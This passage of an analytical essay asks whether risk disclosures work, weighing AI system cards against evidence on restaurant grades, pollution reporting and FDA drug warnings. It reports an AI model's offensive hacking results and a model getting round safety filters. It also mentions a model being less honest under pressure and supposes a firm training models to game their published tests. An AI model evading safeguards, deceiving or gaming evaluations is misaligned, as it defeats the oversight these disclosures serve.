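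Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, guessed in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* that the model was "probably not as bad as they say", and pointed readers to an analysis by Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in AI and cybersecurity. But he also praised Anthropic's restraint. His main complaint was that outsiders couldn't tell a real danger from an advertisement, and he concluded that governments should oversee releases.

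In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport made a more technical case. He noted that Anthropic's earlier model, Opus 4.6, had already found over 500 such flaws, and that the new model scored 83.1% on one security benchmark, against 66.6% for Opus 4.6. He saw this as steady progress, not a nightmarish leap. He also cited a test in which small, cheap models recovered much of the same analysis. But a reader pointed out beneath the essay that the testers had given those models the flawed code, often with a hint. Most of the difficulty lies in finding that code among everything else.

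Other critics think the warnings distract from present harms. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch, contrasts AI firms with cigarette makers, who answered evidence of harm by calling for more research. AI executives, he argues, talk about the end of civilization so that politicians will neglect discrimination and deepfakes. He notes that the president of the European Commission adopted the language of extinction in September 2023 and within months was pushing to weaken the EU's AI Act. That timing fits his theory but could have other causes. The linguist Emily Bender takes a similar view in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), calling the alarms "unsubstantiated claims of power". Sacks suspects nearly the opposite motive, that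 the warnings are meant to bring in regulation, and the two explanations can hardly both be right. In August, as Fortune (2026) reported, he accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that license drivers.

### Whether the danger was real, and whether it sold anything

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of Mythos Preview. AISI reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish a simulated attack on a company network, a 32-step task that would take a person about 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

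Newport was right that the ability had been building for some time. But a model that reliably gets halfway through an attack is much less of a threat than one that sometimes finishes it. The institute also noted that the simulated network had no active defenders and that the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so the result didn't establish that it could break into a well-defended system. A month later, a newer version finished the same attack in six of ten attempts and a second one, which no model had completed before, in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

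These results are good evidence that Anthropic didn't invent the danger. The announcement could still have been an advertisement too, since a true statement can sell a product. Newcomer's *Rapid Improvements in Foundation Models Surprise Even the Optimists* found investors and executives "almost uniformly impressed" by Mythos that week.

Anthropic's defenders reply that a company looking for sales would have sold the model. This is a fair point, though it is hard to estimate how much revenue Anthropic lost by withholding it. If Anthropic was short of computing power, as some of its defenders believed, it could not have served many more customers anyway. Its revenue still grew 14-fold in the second quarter, according to Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026). But that growth doesn't establish that fear helped the business, because Anthropic was also selling models it had not called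 too dangerous to release.

By August, Amodei was facing the opposite complaint, that his warnings had turned the public against AI. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, he called the problem "a crisis of trust" that went back decades. He wrote that people suspected companies and governments of always looking for new ways to take advantage of them, and that cheerful advertising wouldn't change their minds. He thought the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that they hadn't yet delivered the benefits they had promised. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, still thought his constant talk of a safety problem was itself a problem.

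Warnings that drive the public away are poor advertising to them, but could still work on investors and corporate buyers, who were impressed in April when, by Pew's figures in the Axios report, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. Yet Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei and Altman had both softened their messages about lost jobs as their companies prepared to sell shares. If they believed that fear attracted investors, they would have had good reason to strengthen those messages, although warnings about job losses make AI look less impressive than warnings about its hacking ability.

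If the advertising works, a buyer reads a frightening card, decides that the model must be worth having, and accepts more risk for an expected benefit. That may be a mistake, but it isn't normalization of risk in the strict sense, because familiarity didn't cause it.

### Who should raise the alarm, and how often

Anthropic's cybersecurity assessment took up about six pages of a card of more than 200, and compared the model only with the company's own models. Some people sympathetic to Anthropic thought such an extraordinary claim needed more evidence before publication. Others replied that a carmaker that suspects a brake fault should report it before the proof is overwhelming, and that if the public mocks early reports, companies will report problems later.

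One proposal is for an evaluator, rather than the developer, to give the early warning. Anthropic could have formed its partnerships quietly and let AISI announce what the model could do. AISI had no product to sell, and even cynics treated its findings with more respect than the company's. This seems a good idea if the evaluator has enough time and access. Some suspicion would remain, because evaluators depend on the firms for access and people may come to see them as partners. The developer also sees the danger first, and someone has to tell the software makers whose products need fixing.

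The case for restraint rests largely on warning fatigue, the weakening of people's response as warnings multiply or seem not to come true. Some of this weakening may be sensible. Suppose ten of every hundred new models are dangerous, and a firm warns about nine of those ten. If it also warns about nine of the ninety harmless models, half its warnings are justified. If it warns about 72 of the ninety, only one warning in nine is justified, and readers are right to take its warnings less seriously.

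A warning that prevents harm can later look false. If Anthropic's partners fix the flaws that Mythos finds, the attacks never happen, and people may remember the episode as hype. A firm that expects the public to dismiss its next warning then has a reason to make it more alarming, much like the advisers who inflated their figures because they expected people to discount them.

So far the public doesn't seem worn out by warnings about AI. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned after four months and accused AI labs of "gambling with our lives". According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, his warning drew 142 million views on X and prompted members of Congress to call for new rules, although Amodei and others had been giving Axios similar warnings for years. Coxon had given up his job, which made it hard to dismiss him as a salesman, and an AI security incident at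 OpenAI had already alarmed Washington. The response suggests that the risk could still frighten people, and that if they were tired of anything, it was of hearing companies warn about their own products.

### What each claim predicts

The four claims often lead to the same complaint about system cards, but they predict different behaviour.

| Claim | What should happen if it is true | What would count against it |
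|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | Objections to the same stated risk fade from card to card, with no new evidence of safety or benefit. A new kind of danger still causes alarm. | A repeated admission meets as much resistance as the first. |
| Moral licensing | A firm takes fewer precautions soon after disclosing a risk, even for the first time. | Making firms disclose a risk leaves their precautions unchanged or improves them. |
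| Shifted blame | After an accident, people blame the firm less and the user more if the firm had given a warning. | People blame the firm just as much as they would have without the warning. |
| Advertising | Demand or investment rises after a frightening disclosure, and firms give dangerous strengths more prominence than embarrassing failures. | Buyers stay away, or firms publicize their failures just as prominently. |

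Timing helps distinguish familiarity from licensing. Familiarity needs repetition, so it can't explain why a firm becomes careless straight after publishing its first card. Familiarity also weakens the advertising effect over time, because a warning stops impressing people once it stops frightening them.

The cards partly test the advertising claim. OpenAI published the racial gap in its child-safety classifier, and Anthropic published Fable 5.1's poorer honesty under pressure. Neither result makes the product sound more powerful. Advertising may well explain how firms announce their most dangerous models, but not why they publish results like these.

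## The case that disclosure works only when someone can act on it

Perhaps most people never respond to system cards. Both sides of the dispute assume that the cards affect people, either by giving them something to demand or by getting them used to danger. But the American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think people usually don't respond when the law makes one party inform another. Other scholars have found that disclosure can work if the people who receive it are able to use it.

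### Fifty forms at a mortgage closing

*The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) reviewed research on loans, medical consent, online contracts and many other fields. It concluded that people mostly don't read disclosures, don't understand what they read, or don't use what they understand. Only about one person in 1,000 scrolled through the terms of an online contract before agreeing to it. Those who did spent a median of 29 seconds on pages that averaged more than 2,000 words. One software company hid a $1,000 offer in its licence agreement, and nobody claimed it until four months and 3,000 downloads later.

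People who try to understand risk figures don't always succeed. In a large study of breast-cancer patients, fewer than half understood the survival rates and fewer than a fifth understood the recurrence rates, even though these patients thought the figures important and had consulted many sources.

*More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) explains why simplifying a disclosure form, the usual remedy, may achieve little. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau designed a clearer mortgage form, which did well in tests. But a borrower signing for a mortgage receives at least 50 forms, often more than 100 pages in all, and the bureau controls only one of them. Ben-Shahar calls this the accumulation problem. He compares attention to a common pasture that every lawmaker uses without considering the loss to the others.

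The two professors allow for exceptions. They call nutrition labels relatively successful, though they suspect tastes were changing anyway. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* argues that the professors overreach and ignore many cases in which disclosure seems to work.

Ben-Shahar holds that the experts who digest information for consumers don't need mandated disclosure to do it. This part of their argument fits AI badly. A restaurant critic can judge a restaurant by eating there, but outsiders can't find out how often a model got round safety filters inside Anthropic unless Anthropic tells them.

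### From a published fact to a safer product

Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, studied eighteen disclosure policies and agree that such policies are "frequently ineffective or counterproductive". They differ from the sceptics in thinking that one can predict which will work. Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, describe a cycle of six steps that a successful policy has to complete:

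1. A rule requires organizations to disclose something.
2. New information reaches the public.
3. Users notice the information, understand it and weigh it.
4. Users change what they do.
5. The organization notices the change and works out the reason for it.
6. The organization improves its product or conduct.

Users are most likely to reach the fourth step if the information matters to them, is easy to understand and arrives when and where they are already making a choice. Similarly, firms respond only if a fall in sales is large enough to matter and managers can tell what caused it.

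Completing the cycle isn't enough if people respond in the wrong way. A shopper might use a nutrition label to choose biscuits that are low in calories but high in saturated fat. The label was meant to reduce the risk of heart disease, but it has only changed which biscuits the shopper buys.

Disclosure can fail even when the information is important. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine estimated that medical errors in hospitals killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year, and some hospitals were ten times safer than others. Yet Fung and colleagues judged that state systems for disclosing errors had failed. Patients went where their doctors and insurers sent them, errors were hard to define, and often few people saw them.

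### Letter grades in Los Angeles

Restaurant grading in Los Angeles County became the standard example of disclosure that works. Inspectors had scored restaurants for years, but diners didn't see the results. In November 1997, a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. From January 1998, inspectors gave each restaurant a card for its window, with an A for a score of 90 or more, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Some cities in the county made restaurants display the card, while others at first left the choice to the owner.

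Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) analysed inspections and tax records for 13,544 restaurants. Before the grade cards were introduced, changes in a restaurant's hygiene score had no effect on its revenue. Once display was mandatory, restaurants with an A took in 5.7% more than before, or nearly $15,000 a year on average. Those with a B gained about 0.7%, and those with a C lost about 1%. Hygiene scores, adjusted for changes in the scoring rules, rose by 5.3%, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%.

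The hospital figure was crucial because inspectors might simply have given more generous scores once a B cost the owner money. The fall in illness was evidence that the kitchens really were cleaner.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that the fall was better explained by the end of a salmonella outbreak. The outbreak hit southern California in the mid-1990s and was one of the largest in the state's history. It was apparently caused mainly by contamination at a single egg ranch, and it was fading just as the grades came in. Neighbouring Orange County didn't grade its restaurants, yet its salmonella rate fell by 41% in 1998, compared with 20% in Los Angeles. When Ho and colleagues applied the original statistical model to the other southern counties, as if those counties had introduced grades that year,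 they found much the same apparent effect.

In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintain that illness fell markedly in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California. They accept that the difference between Los Angeles and the rest of southern California is statistically insignificant, and suggest that the policy may have affected nearby counties too. But that wouldn't explain why Orange County improved more than Los Angeles in 1998, or why both had been improving since before the grades existed.

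Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the findings on revenue and scores, so it still seems likely that diners used the grades and that owners had money at stake. It is much less certain that the food became safer, because the hospital data no longer rule out lenient scoring by inspectors. The Transparency Policy Project, which Fung, Graham and Weil direct, itself notes some evidence that inspectors became more lenient over time.

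Where people see a grade also matters. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes a project that put San Francisco's hygiene scores on the review site Yelp. Customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to the others. An alert shown only for restaurants with poor scores reduced those intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received an alert were less likely to get a second.

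### Factories that promised cuts before anyone saw the figures

Since the late 1980s, American factories have reported their releases of every listed chemical once a year to the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record. Someone who lives beside a factory can't move house as easily as a diner can choose another restaurant. Home buyers have more choice, but Fung and colleagues point out that estate agents' offices don't display the figures.

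Manufacturers reacted anyway, promising drastic cuts in pollution nearly a year before the public saw the first figures, according to Fung and colleagues. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) also reports that some chemical companies began reducing pollution before the press and public had responded. So a disclosure may work even if hardly anyone reads it, provided managers expect trouble from the few who will. That expectation was reasonable, since environmental groups later ranked the factories and made the data searchable by postcode.

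It is harder to say how much the air and water improved. Fung and colleagues conclude that total releases of harmful chemicals fell, but that some manufacturers may have switched to more toxic unlisted chemicals, and others merely changed how they estimated their releases. A plant that reports 100 tons one year and 60 the next may have cut its pollution by 40%, replaced 40 tons of a listed solvent with an unlisted one, or adopted a formula that gives lower estimates.

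An AI firm could do the same by training its next model to score higher on the tests in its card while the model gets worse at something nobody measures. Hospitals have responded similarly to public report cards. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite research in which providers became reluctant to treat severely ill patients, who would have worsened their ratings.

### Mine-safety records that were already public

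The Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 US financial reform law, required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to include their safety records in their financial reports. The records were already public elsewhere, but the law put them in a document that investors were already reading. Researchers could compare these owners' mines with those of unregistered owners.

Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* reports that at the mines of 151 owners, citations for safety violations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% relative to the other mines, and injuries fell by 13%. Productivity also fell, which suggests that companies were working on safety and not just improving their paperwork.

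An early draft of the research, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, also reported that a company's share price fell by 0.39% on average when it disclosed that inspectors had found an imminent danger at one of its mines. For a company worth $1 billion, that is a $3.9 million loss in value.

The records hadn't changed, so this is good evidence that where a fact appears can matter. It is also encouraging for people who want better use of system cards, because a few figures from a card might have more effect in a purchasing questionnaire or an investor's report than on page 140 of the original.

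### Warnings on everything

California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, is the usual example of warnings that have become too common to be useful. Businesses must warn people before exposing them to any of about 900 chemicals the state lists as causes of cancer or reproductive harm. Private citizens can sue a business that fails to warn, but there is no comparable penalty for warning unnecessarily, so Californians see the signs in car parks, hotels and coffee shops.

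Suppose five buildings in every hundred expose visitors to a serious amount of a listed chemical, and ninety display the sign, including those five. Seeing the sign raises a visitor's estimate of the chance of serious exposure only from 5% to about 5.6%. Going next door won't help, because the neighbours probably have the sign too. The law may still do some good, since a manufacturer that wants to avoid the label can remove the chemical, but that benefit doesn't depend on customers learning anything from the warning.

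Many model cards contain warnings that readers can't act on. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. All but two had a card, and about three-quarters had fields specifically about safety. But the safety sections often relied on broad disclaimers, such as that a model may generate harmful content, without explaining how the developer had tested it or what had gone wrong. That disclaimer is true of nearly every language model, so it can't help anyone choose between them. The long system cards from OpenAI and Anthropic are much more specific, but a phrase such as "low, but still not negligible" would become just as uninformative if every firm used it.

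### Who can act on a system card

These cases suggest four conditions that make disclosure more likely to work:

- The reader has an alternative, such as another restaurant or another company's shares.
- The items are comparable, so that the reader can tell a safer one from a more dangerous one.
- Someone other than the discloser verifies the information.
- The discloser bears a cost if the news is bad.

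The mine-safety records met all four reasonably well. Toxic-release reporting had some success with weak verification and few alternatives for residents, so a disclosure can probably do without one or two of the conditions. A 200-page system card does much better for some readers than for others:

| | Ordinary user | Business buyer | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative | Yes, for risks to the user | Yes, but switching can be expensive | Can criticize or advise, but not stop a release |
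| Comparable | Hardly at all | Partly, by testing models on its own work | Partly, with a lot of effort |
| Verified | Has to trust others | Can check performance, but not the firm's internal findings | Can rerun public tests, but not internal ones |
| Cost to the developer | One lost subscription | A lost contract | Bad publicity, if others listen |

An ordinary user would need about two hours to read an average-length system card. If the card reveals that a chatbot often invents facts, the user can switch to another. But switching doesn't protect anyone from a stranger who uses the first model to make a weapon. The developer also sees only a cancelled subscription and can't tell that a paragraph on biology caused it, so the cycle fails at the fifth step.

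Business buyers are better placed to act on disclosures, because a large customer can explain why it is leaving and ask for changes before it signs. But it will mainly ask about risks to itself, such as leaked data or faulty code. Chae and colleagues also found essentially no relationship between a model's popularity and how much its card covered safety and governance. This casts some doubt on the theory that competition for software developers improves documentation, since competition may only ensure that a card exists. The evidence is limited, though, because all the models were already popular and downloading a model is not the same as buying it.

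Comparing models is difficult even for specialists. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 100,000 published test results for 5,816 AI models in *Evaluation Cards*. For 98.2% of model-test pairs, only one organization had reported a result, so it could not be checked against another. About 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their figures differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half of cases.

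Specialists are the most likely to read the whole card, but they have the least direct power over the product. A doctor who reads a new drug warning can prescribe something else, but a biologist who finds a weak argument in a system card has to persuade customers, journalists or officials to care. The environmental groups that ranked factories also had to persuade others and seem to have succeeded, though Weil and colleagues caution that such groups may have their own agendas.

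Weil and colleagues also advise governments to look for other tools when there are no agreed measures of a risk, or when nobody can explain it clearly to the public. The risk of people losing control of AI currently fits that description. Weil and colleagues prefer a ban when people's varied responses to information would leave an unacceptable hazard in place, as with mercury in food.

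## Do warnings change behaviour? Evidence from drug labels

American drug warnings have had very uneven effects, even though doctors are trained to weigh risks and can often prescribe another drug. Researchers can measure these effects by counting prescriptions before and after a warning appears. In some cases, the main worry is that the warning deterred people too much.

### How a drug risk reaches a patient

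In the United States, the manufacturer usually writes the first draft of a prescription drug's label and has about a month to argue over the wording, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes the final decision, as Gianutsos (2026), a retired pharmacy professor, explains in a course for pharmacists. For the most serious risks, the FDA requires a boxed warning, the most prominent warning on the label. The text can't exceed 20 lines, and every box has the same format so that doctors recognize it at once. More than 400 products have a boxed warning.

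Most American states follow the learned intermediary doctrine, under which a manufacturer meets its legal duty to warn by adequately warning the doctor, who then decides what to tell the patient. A patient harmed by a risk the manufacturer didn't adequately disclose can sue for failure to warn, but usually has to show that a better warning would have changed the doctor's decision.

Drug manufacturers have a reason to mention every risk they know about, because they could be sued for leaving one out. But they also have a reason to keep the worst risks out of a boxed warning, because they may lose sales if doctors switch to a drug that doesn't have one. A manufacturer can do both by putting the risks in a long list of side effects in ordinary type.

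Drug labels are also incomplete at launch. Gianutsos cites a study of 222 drugs approved between 2001 and 2010, which found 123 later safety actions, including 61 boxed warnings and three withdrawals. The median time from approval to the first action was 4.2 years. AI developers often replace a model within months, so a system card may be out of date before anyone discovers what it left out.

### Which warnings worked

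Stacie Dusetzina, a health policy researcher then at Harvard, led a review of two decades of FDA warnings, *Impact of FDA Risk Communications on Health Care Utilization and Health Behaviors* (*Medical Care*, 2012). The team screened 1,432 articles and found only 49 that set out to measure a warning's effects. Of these, 25 examined boxed warnings, 23 public advisories or safety alerts, and 14 letters to healthcare providers, with some examining more than one type. A third of the studies were about antidepressants.

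The results depended heavily on what the FDA had asked doctors to do. The examples below come from *Study* (2012), UChicago Medicine's account of the review. Some of the review's authors worked at the university.

| Request | Usual result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Beware of a serious side effect | Varied widely | Patients moved from the diabetes drug rosiglitazone to less risky drugs after a warning about heart problems |
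| Avoid the drug in certain patients | Use fell in those patients, and in others too | Adults as well as children took fewer antidepressants |
| Don't combine it with certain other drugs | Slow change, often after repeated warnings | The FDA first warned about combinations with cisapride, a heartburn drug, in February 1995, but large changes came only after a third alert in June 1998 |
| Monitor patients more closely | No large or lasting effect | Doctors didn't test the blood sugar of patients on antipsychotics any more often |

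Dusetzina and her colleagues concluded that warnings worked better when they were simple, specific and repeated, and when doctors had an alternative to prescribe. The rosiglitazone warning was easy to follow because doctors only had to prescribe a different drug, whereas monitoring takes repeated effort from the doctor, the laboratory and the patient. But an easy instruction could also fail. The FDA told doctors not to prescribe one class of asthma drug without a second drug to control the disease, such as an inhaled steroid. Few patients had been getting both, and the warning didn't significantly increase the number.

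Evidence from Scotland also suggests that wording matters. Regulators there warned in 2004 and 2009 about giving antipsychotics to people with dementia. *Differential Impact of Two Risk Communications on Antipsychotic Prescribing* found much stronger evidence of reduced prescribing from the 2004 warning than from the 2009 one. Its conclusions fit earlier findings that warnings have more effect when they specify what prescribers should do.

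Drugs can stay on the market with a boxed warning. In a study of almost a million patients in ten American health plans, more than 40% received at least one drug with a boxed warning that could have applied to them over 30 months. AHRQ PSNet's *FDA drug prescribing warnings* (2010), a summary from a US government research agency, observes that the warnings often failed to prevent use. That isn't necessarily a problem, because a doctor may read the warning and correctly decide that the benefit is worth the risk.

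Doctors almost never gave pregnant women a drug whose warning absolutely ruled out use in pregnancy. But according to AHRQ's *Physician compliance with medication black box warnings is mixed*, patients didn't get the recommended initial laboratory test for nearly half of 74,666 new prescriptions. Doctors seem to have obeyed clear prohibitions but often neglected routine checks. Gianutsos mentions one possible excuse, that there is little evidence some of the tests prevent harm.

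The warning on droperidol, a drug for nausea after surgery, may have deterred too much use. In 2001 the FDA added a boxed warning about dangerous heart rhythms and told doctors to monitor the patient's heart for two to three hours after giving the drug. Hospitals switched to drugs that needed less monitoring and almost stopped using droperidol. But most of the patients who died had received between 25 and 250 milligrams, while the usual dose for nausea was about 1 milligram. Independent reviewers found that low doses were about as safe as the alternatives. The FDA kept the warning and explained that it applied to the larger doses on the approved label.

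### Antidepressants and young people

In October 2003 the FDA warned that antidepressants might be associated with suicidal thoughts and behaviour in people under 18. It ordered a boxed warning a year later, and in 2007 extended it to adults under 25. The evidence came from the FDA's combined analysis of randomized trials, in which young people taking antidepressants had suicidal thoughts or behaviour about twice as often as those taking a placebo (relative risk 1.95, 95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.98). Most of these events were thoughts, not attempts. Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry (2020), in *Duty to Warn*, note that nobody in the trials died by suicide, but that most trials excluded actively suicidal patients and gave the rest very regular attention.

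The FDA wanted doctors to watch their young patients more closely. If a patient gets worse soon after starting treatment, the doctor may assume the dose is too low and raise it, when the drug itself is the cause.

Twenty years later, Stephen Soumerai of Harvard and colleagues reviewed the evidence in *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings* (2024). They identified 34 studies and kept the 11 whose designs could detect an abrupt change in a trend. Only one of the 11 had measured whether doctors monitored patients for suicidal thoughts, and it found no improvement. Fewer than 5% of young patients saw a doctor as often as the FDA recommended, both before and after the warnings.

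MDedge's *FDA Antidepressant Warnings Tied to Increase in Suicidality* reports that, in the review, doctor visits for depression and diagnoses of depression fell by 20% to 45% after the warnings, and antidepressant use fell by 20% to 50%. In three studies, poisonings with psychiatric drugs (a stand-in for suicide attempts) and suicide deaths among young people had been flat or falling before the warnings and rose abruptly afterwards. According to Howell's *The potential danger of unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings*, the review counted 35 findings of harm, eight neutral findings and none showing the effects the FDA had hoped for. When one organization tried to enforce closer monitoring by requiring doctors to get approval for refills, the number of new prescriptions that patients ever refilled fell by about half.

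A Canadian survey of 2,400 paediatricians, which Gianutsos describes, helps to explain how a warning could reduce treatment without improving monitoring. About three-quarters of the doctors knew of a similar warning in Canada. Of those, 80% had changed how they prescribed, but only about a third were monitoring their patients more closely.

### One of the studies behind the alarm

In *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2014) used records from 11 health plans covering about 7.5 million people. They estimated the trend in each age group from 2000 to 2003, projected it to the end of 2006, and compared the projection with the actual figures.

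| Change from projected trend | Ages 10–17 | Ages 18–29 | Ages 30–64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antidepressant use | −31.0% | −24.3% | −14.5% |
| The same, per 100,000 people | −696 | −1,216 | −1,621 |
| Poisonings with psychiatric drugs | +21.7% | +33.7% | +5.2% (not statistically significant) |
| The same, per 100,000 people | +2 | +4 | +0.5 |

Deaths by suicide, which the researchers could follow until 2008, didn't change in any age group.

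The boxed warning covered only people under 18 until 2007, but use also declined in both adult groups. Measured per 100,000 people, it fell most among those over 30. If the warning caused these declines, this is a clear case of a warning about one group changing the treatment of others.

The figures on poisoning are less certain. They amount to about 77 extra cases in one quarter among 2.5 million young people, while roughly 25,000 fewer of them were taking antidepressants. In the research Lu and colleagues relied on, about 80% of such poisonings were suicide attempts, but the measure identified only 38% of attempts. In Psychiatric News' *Are FDA Antidepressant Warnings Linked to Rise in Youth Suicides?* (2014), the psychiatrist Mark Olfson said the measure was only loosely related to suicide attempts and that growing misuse of stimulants could explain the rise. When Lu and colleagues counted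 poisonings with any drug, the increase among young adults disappeared, but a 13.9% increase remained among adolescents.

### Did the warning cost lives?

In spring 2026, the psychiatrist Arif Khan and two co-authors argued in *Regulation*, a Cato Institute magazine, that the boxed warning had backfired. They pointed out that the suicide rate among children aged 10 to 14 had tripled since the early 2000s, and they wanted the FDA to move the warning from its box to the ordinary list of precautions.

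Marc Stone, Andrew Mosholder and Tarek Hammad replied in the Cato Institute's *In Defense of the Boxed Warning*. Stone and Hammad had helped carry out the FDA analyses that supported the warning, so they were defending their own work, but their objections are strong. Between early 2005 and the end of 2007, antidepressant prescriptions for young people fell by 20%. If this was causing deaths, the suicide rate should have risen, but it fell by 46% among girls aged 10 to 14 and by 30% among girls aged 15 to 19, with smaller falls among boys. Prescribing returned to its earlier level by about 2011. The steep rise in suicides among girls began in 2013 or 2014, when doctors were prescribing more antidepressants than before the warning.

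The three critics also doubt that the boxed warning caused the fall in prescribing. Frightening news reports and lawsuits came before the warning. Several popular brands were losing their patents, and manufacturers cut spending on promotion by about 35% between 2004 and 2006. Prescriptions fell in every age group up to 54, which looks more like an effect of reduced marketing than of a warning about children.

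The Cato Institute's *Barriers to Care Remain* concedes that it is hard to establish that the warning caused suicides. It suggests that the warning's effects were slow to appear because pharmacies were still using up stock with the old labels. But Lu and colleagues found that antidepressant use fell abruptly, so old labels can't explain why suicides would have risen years later. The paper's complaint about access to the evidence is stronger. Khan, one of its authors, had asked for the trial data behind the FDA's analysis, and Stone had told him that they were confidential. Outsiders who want to check an AI firm's internal findings face the same difficulty, which arose in the drug case even though a government agency had done the analysis.

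Both sides cite Europe as evidence. European labels say doctors should not use these drugs to treat under-18s, which sounds stricter than the American warning, yet youth suicide rates there have generally been stable or falling. Stone and colleagues take this as evidence that strict warnings don't cause suicides. Khan and colleagues replied that the European warning appears among the ordinary precautions and lets doctors treat a child who needs the drug. Comparisons between countries can't settle the question because too many other things differ.

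It is fairly safe to conclude that treatment fell, that the fall spread to people the FDA hadn't meant to warn, and that the hoped-for monitoring didn't happen. The claim that the warning increased suicide deaths is much weaker. Psychiatric News' *Youth Suicides Increased After FDA Required Antidepressant Warnings* (2020) reports a 2020 study that found more suicide deaths among young people after the warnings. But Lu and colleagues had found no change, and the timing fits poorly with the idea that the warning caused the deaths.

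Prescribing recovered even though the boxed warning was still there. Perhaps doctors had got used to it, which would be normalization of risk. But they may also have seen the drugs help their patients, or had more depressed patients to treat. *A 10-Year Analysis of the Effects of Media Coverage of Regulatory Warnings* found a similar pattern in Britain and the Netherlands, where changes in antidepressant use coincided with bursts of media coverage and didn't last, and use doubled over the decade. The public may react much more to news about a warning than to the warning itself.

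### How minor side effects hide major ones

A warning can also fail because it contains too much. *The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct to Consumer Drug Advertisements* (Sivanathan and Kakkar, 2017) reports six experiments with 3,059 Americans. In one, 804 people listened to a real advertisement for the antidepressant Cymbalta. Half heard all 78 seconds, and half heard a version without the three seconds that listed three minor side effects. The people who heard the full list rated the drug's side effects as less severe overall.

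People who heard the longer version had been paying attention, and remembered an average of 3.18 of the major side effects, compared with 2.78 for those who heard the shorter version. Sivanathan and Kakkar think that people average the severity of the side effects when they should add it up. Suppose a listener rates two major side effects at 9 out of 10 for severity and two minor ones at 1. Including the minor ones raises the total from 18 to 20 but lowers the average from 9 to 5.

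The researchers found the same effect with printed advertisements for a sleeping pill and a drug for attention deficit disorder, and with a one-page summary of another drug's benefits and harms. Across the experiments, adding the minor side effects lowered severity ratings by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation, a small effect. The effect disappeared when they printed the major side effects in large, bold red type and the minor ones in ordinary black.

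The evidence that the longer lists made the drugs more appealing is weaker. People who rated the side effects as less severe tended to find the drug more attractive, but in most of the experiments the researchers detected no direct effect of the longer list on attractiveness. And the participants were judging advertisements, not deciding whether to take a drug a doctor had recommended.

The same thing could easily happen with system cards. A card of more than 200 pages can include both evidence that a model can help with biological weapons and small changes in politeness or translation. A reader who forms a general impression of the whole card may be less worried than one who read only the worst page. A short summary of the most serious risks should help, but only if the firm leaves out the minor ones.

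### Boxes removed and advertisements threatened

Regulators have been reconsidering how much to warn. In 2016, the FDA removed a boxed warning from bupropion, a drug that helps people stop smoking, after a large trial found that it caused no more serious psychiatric problems than a placebo or nicotine replacement. The agency had given a similar warning to varenicline, another stop-smoking drug. Varenicline use fell by 38% among patients in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, according to *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use Associated With US Food and Drug Administration Drug Safety Communications*. If the warning caused even part of that fall, some people probably kept smoking because they were warned about a risk that the later trial didn't confirm.

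In November 2025 the FDA began removing warnings about heart disease, breast cancer and dementia from the boxes of hormone treatments for menopause. *The FDA removes long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (Perrone, 2025) reported that the change affected more than 20 products and that some doctors thought the decision process was flawed. The FDA has since approved new labels for the first six products. It argues that the old warnings exaggerated the danger, because women who start treatment within ten years of menopause have fewer fractures and a lower risk of death. It adds that only about 2 million American women aged 46 to 65 received a prescription in 2020, when there were about 41 million aged 45 to 64. The warning can't explain the whole gap, because many women don't need the treatment.

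In Britain, by contrast, the medicines regulator, the MHRA (2026), announced in October 2026 a new boxed warning about suicidal thoughts for antidepressant patient leaflets, along with a card in or on the packet. It says it wants to make existing warnings clearer without discouraging use. The American experience gives some reason to doubt that this is possible, though the MHRA also plans a leaflet covering both benefits and risks, for doctors to give patients when they first discuss the drugs. Researchers will be able to see whether prescribing or monitoring changes.

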